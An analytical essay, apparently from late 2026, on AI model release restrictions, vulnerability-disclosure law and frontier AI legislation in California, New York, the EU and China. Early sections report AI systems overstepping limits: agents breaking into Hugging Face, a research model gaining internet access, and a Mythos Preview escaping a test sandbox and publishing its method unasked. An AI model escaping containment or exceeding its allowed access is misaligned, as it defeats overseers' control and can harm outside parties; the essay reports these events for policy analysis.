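OpenAI's written rule did affect a launch. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as the framework called for. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It went ahead with a public version, adding stronger safeguards that sometimes interrupted legitimate work.

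OpenAI had written the framework when it required little, so this is probably the clearest case in 2026 of an early rule shaping a decision once the danger was real. But OpenAI might have slowed down even without the framework, because it was also investigating how agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company that had pledged in 2019 not to get ahead of OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and that OpenAI had since deactivated the unreleased one.

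Two more pauses followed. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access. Staff must also now write safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

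Release norms such as GPT-2's governed who outside the company could use a model, so they did not cover this kind of danger. Anthropic had a similar incident when researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview, during a test, to escape from a secure environment and send a message to one of them. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model widely, its first such review. Both companies have therefore added a decision point before the decision about outside access, which OpenAI rehearsed in 2019.

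On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI said its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. A model kept internal would satisfy the strictest release norm, but it could still escape or give one company a great deal of power.

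### A proposal to limit capability

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could exceed a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

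Such an agreement would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise, since a company that stopped at a shared limit would not fall behind. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The earlier game theory suggests this is a serious problem, because cooperation weakens when a company can break an agreement unnoticed for a long time.

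### Did GPT-2 cause any of this?

Jack Clark led OpenAI's policy team when the company withheld GPT-2. He left in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei. This shared history suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic was following the GPT-2 precedent with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* partly interprets it that way.

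If GPT-2's staged release set a precedent that guided developers in 2026, there should be some evidence of its influence in the years between. According to The Decoder, the industry dropped the idea of withholding models and chose to test them, add safeguards and release them. The influence is better documented at OpenAI, which had linked GPT-2's staged release to its later policy of iterative deployment and, in April 2026, listed iterative deployment among the principles behind GPT-5.4-Cyber. But by then OpenAI was using the idea to argue for wider access than Anthropic allowed.

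Staff moving from OpenAI to Anthropic could explain why Anthropic acted first. It explains less about OpenAI, which restricted Astra years after Clark and the Amodeis had left, and nothing about the White House. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of temperament, because people cautious enough to withhold GPT-2 might have withheld Mythos Preview even if GPT-2 had never existed.

Visible danger best explains why restrictions returned when they did. Tests had shown a jump in models' ability to build attacks, and the restrictions spread within months to a competitor and a government. But the danger does not explain the form the restrictions took. OpenAI first gave everyone a weak version of GPT-2, whereas Anthropic gave the full Mythos Preview to organisations that could repair the software at risk. Anthropic's approach is much closer to an embargo on a software flaw, where people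 who can fix the flaw learn of it before the public does. Anthropic's team included experienced security researchers such as Nicholas Carlini, so software security may have influenced Glasswing more than GPT-2 did.

Records of Anthropic's discussions between February and April 2026 would help settle the question, especially if they showed someone changing their mind because of GPT-2. Interviews like Shevlane's about GPT-2 would also help. A natural experiment may come sooner, because the period in which Anthropic expected others to catch up began on 2 December. If a developer with no former OpenAI staff and no tradition of staged release holds back a comparable model, danger alone is probably enough to make developers do so. If it publishes the weights, precedent and former OpenAI staff look more important, although a company that relies on open weights to attract users would also have a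 commercial reason to publish.

For now, the danger of the models seems to explain most of what developers did. GPT-2 may have given them some vocabulary and shown them that a laboratory could withhold a model, be mocked for it and recover.

### Had the false alarm cost laboratories their credibility?

Critics in 2019 feared that a warning about a harmless model would lead people to ignore a later warning. If they were right, we would expect security experts to have dismissed the warning about Mythos Preview.

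Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had reached the public without a catastrophe. Epoch found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had a stronger objection. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and he saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Curl's code was among the most thoroughly checked in the world, which makes it a hard test, but his result supports Epoch's doubt about how much better the model was at finding flaws.

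Other people with no stake in Anthropic took the warning seriously. Willison, who in 2024 had looked back at GPT-2's false alarm, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified this time. He had read similar reports from Stenberg and from Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, and he found the line of code that fixed a 27-year-old flaw the model had discovered in the operating system OpenBSD.

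Anthropic could show flaws that other people had confirmed and repaired, so readers did not have to take its word. OpenAI had no such evidence in 2019, when the harm it described was a guess about how people might use fake text. OpenAI's false alarm may have made readers ask for more proof, and nobody can tell how many would have believed Anthropic's warning more readily without it. But it did not stop the people who had to act. Dozens of organisations began searching their code within weeks, and the US government, if anything, overreacted.

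Anthropic's next warning could be harder to believe because the company called a model too dangerous for the public in April, then sold a safeguarded version in June. If no disaster follows, some people will conclude that the danger was never real, even if the repairs made in those nine weeks helped prevent a disaster.

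## Does writing a voluntary practice into law make it last?

Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause in February 2026 and to withhold Mythos Preview six weeks later, because no law dictated either decision. A legislature can remove that freedom by making a voluntary practice compulsory, as governments did for the handling of software flaws before they did it for AI.

### A standard without a deadline

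When Steve Christey withdrew his disclosure standard in 2002, he could not find another international body to take it on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) eventually published joint standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling. ISO/IEC 29147, which first appeared as *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014), covers how a vendor receives reports and tells users about a flaw. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how the vendor's engineers investigate the report and repair the product between those two steps.

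ISO describes 29147 as a standard for vendors who "choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", so a vendor can ignore every report without breaking any rule. Neither standard sets a number of days after which the finder may publish. Christey's reviewers had argued over this deadline, and leaving it out probably made agreement easier.

International standards also change slowly. ISO/IEC (2019) is still the current version of standard 30111, and ISO/IEC did not register a revision of 29147 until October 2025. By contrast, Project Zero has changed its own disclosure rule four times since 2019.

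### A duty for American agencies

On 2 September 2020, CISA (2020) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires every federal civilian agency to publish a disclosure policy for its internet-accessible systems. The policy must explain where to send a report, what testing the agency allows and what reply to expect. The same day, a White House memorandum instructed agencies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Agencies had until March 2021 to publish a policy and until September 2022 to cover all such systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020).

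The directive lets an agency ask a finder to wait a reasonable time before publishing, but not forbid her to publish. This protects the bargaining power that finders give up in most bug bounties. Paying for reports remains voluntary, and if the flaw is in a commercial product, the agency only has to be willing to work with the vendor. The government can also keep a flaw secret for military or intelligence use under a separate process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the director of the National Security Agency testified that the government tells the affected company about roughly 93% of the flaws it identifies.

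The directive has stayed in force through two changes of president. But the practice was easy to make compulsory, because the Defense Department had been taking such reports since 2016 and no agency makes money by refusing them.

### China's two-day rule and Log4j

China's rules on software vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. People who find a flaw generally may not publish it before the vendor has a fix, and they may not tell any foreign organisation except the vendor about an unpublished flaw. Scott Culp of Microsoft had asked finders for similar restraint in 2001, but he did not want them or the vendors to report flaws to a government.

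The rules soon conflicted with ordinary disclosure practice. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of other programs use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fix by the next day. The ministry said it learned of the flaw on 9 December, and not from Alibaba. It suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

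The engineer fully followed the norm that finders and vendors had worked out. Alibaba said he had followed industry practice, but that the company had not recognised early enough how serious the flaw was. It is unclear whether the two-day duty applied, because Log4j belonged to Apache but Alibaba may have used it in its own products. Other Chinese companies could still conclude that telling only the vendor was risky.

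The ministry's complaint was reasonable, since Chinese networks also used Log4j and the ministry learned of the flaw no sooner than attackers did. But if Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, the Chinese state would have known about the flaw 13 days before the public. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, the government panel that investigated Log4j, worried that such early reports would let China exploit flaws before anyone could patch them. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, traced how reports made to the ministry reach bodies connected to China's intelligence service. This access could be misused, though their work doesn't show how often it has been.

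China's law therefore kept the procedure of private reporting and made it serve a second aim, which may work against the first.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required vendors to report to governments, but only about flaws that attackers are already using and about severe security incidents. A vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

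The WardList case shows how different the two laws are. Under the Chinese rules, the vendor would have had to report the flaw by 9 January, 52 days before it had a patch. The European duty would not have required a report until the vendor learned of the hospital break-in. If it had learned of the break-in on 6 March, its reports would have been due on 7, 9 and 16 March.

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts wrote an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They feared that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws, which spies might use and hackers might steal, and that researchers would become less willing to report flaws. They wanted vendors to report only once users had a fix or some other protection.

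EU legislators kept the deadline but allowed some delay in sharing. The national response team that receives a report normally passes it to ENISA and to teams in other countries where the product is sold, but it can withhold details in exceptional cases. This reduces the risk the experts described without removing it, because one government team still learns of the flaw within a day. Even so, the European rule is much less dangerous than the Chinese one, because at least one attacker already has the flaw by the time the vendor must report it.

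It is too early to know whether the reports protect anyone. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes a basic system at launch, in which companies had to type each report into an English-language web form and might have to submit it again if they chose the wrong national team. The reporting duty won't apply to organisations that support open-source projects until 11 December 2027. The Act's main requirements, including the duty for vendors to have a disclosure policy, start the same day, as do its fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover.

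### The AI practices that became duties

California's legislators openly based *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on what developers already did. In the bill's findings, they wrote that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks a best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

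New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a rewritten version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds and required frameworks as SB 53. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

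The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice.

| Voluntary practice | California | New York | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Send it to the EU's AI Office |
| System card | Publish by the time of release | Same | Send a safety report to the AI Office by release |
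| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
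| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. It resembles the other two state laws, but it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which no other state does.

### Excuses that no longer work

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it published the model card three weeks late and argued that the model was only a preview. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. The only exception is for people who are mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model, so a preview that anyone can use would count as a release. The 60 British lawmakers had asked Google to accept a similar rule.

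OpenAI's excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report, that it was "not a frontier model", would be weaker under SB 53 too. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model above the threshold needs a report even if the same company sells a better one. But outsiders usually can't check how much computing power a company used.

The law also makes a company's framework enforceable. In September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra releases, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. This is an allegation that OpenAI broke the law, whereas three years earlier it would have been a complaint about a broken promise. However, only the state's attorney general can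 seek the fine.

In the earlier inequality, the $1 million fine adds almost nothing to what a large developer loses by breaking the norm. Anthropic takes in that much about every 18 minutes, at the $30 billion a year it reported in April. A public finding that a company lied about safety could do far more harm by driving away customers and damaging its reputation, but newspapers could already do some of that harm without a law. The European fines are more likely to matter, since three per cent of $30 billion is $900 million.

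### Making a weak practice permanent

Legislating too soon risks entrenching policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. The report sees the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

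California's definition of an incident was out of date within months. SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it if someone dies or is injured, but the agents only broke into computers, which is probably why it did not apply. The law also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. New York's law uses the same definition.

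This mistake may not last. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). After a public failure, a company has obvious reasons to look cooperative. It may also want a rule that binds its competitors, so that it isn't the only one bearing the expense of extra caution.

A more serious weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework and follow it, but lets them change it, even to weaken it, if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and nothing in it would have prevented the change.

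### Repeal and federal challenge

Legal requirements can disappear too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the reporting duty. But California and New York adopted the 10²⁶ threshold, much as the software industry had reused the time limits in Christey's failed standard.

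In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It created a task force to challenge those laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. Neither is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president and the commission have no power to cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States kept passing AI laws anyway, as ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

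Pressure can get a law changed without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before a judge ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once.

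Congress could override the states more securely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require model cards, safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports nationwide, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Its original text would also stop states from adding new duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so California could not correct its definition of an incident on its own. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. States could then strengthen a weak federal rule, though developers might have to follow several different sets of rules. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and a new House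 takes over in January.

### Which rules can stop a release?

The three state laws mostly regulate what developers disclose. A developer that honestly reports that its model is dangerous may still release it, unless its own framework forbids the release. New York does bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees.

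Legislators had tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down and extensive testing before launch, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite removed that prohibition. The remaining duties were mostly ones that leading developers had already accepted. The state laws are therefore weak evidence that legislation can preserve a practice that developers badly want to abandon.

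European law has more force. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the code of practice, a company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, although it sets most of the criteria itself.

The American government's order took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but it didn't rely on any of these state laws. In July, members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

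In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, as ABC News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California law about unfair business practices, not on SB 53. If the groups win, a judge will impose on all five companies something like the pause that Anthropic once promised to make on its own.
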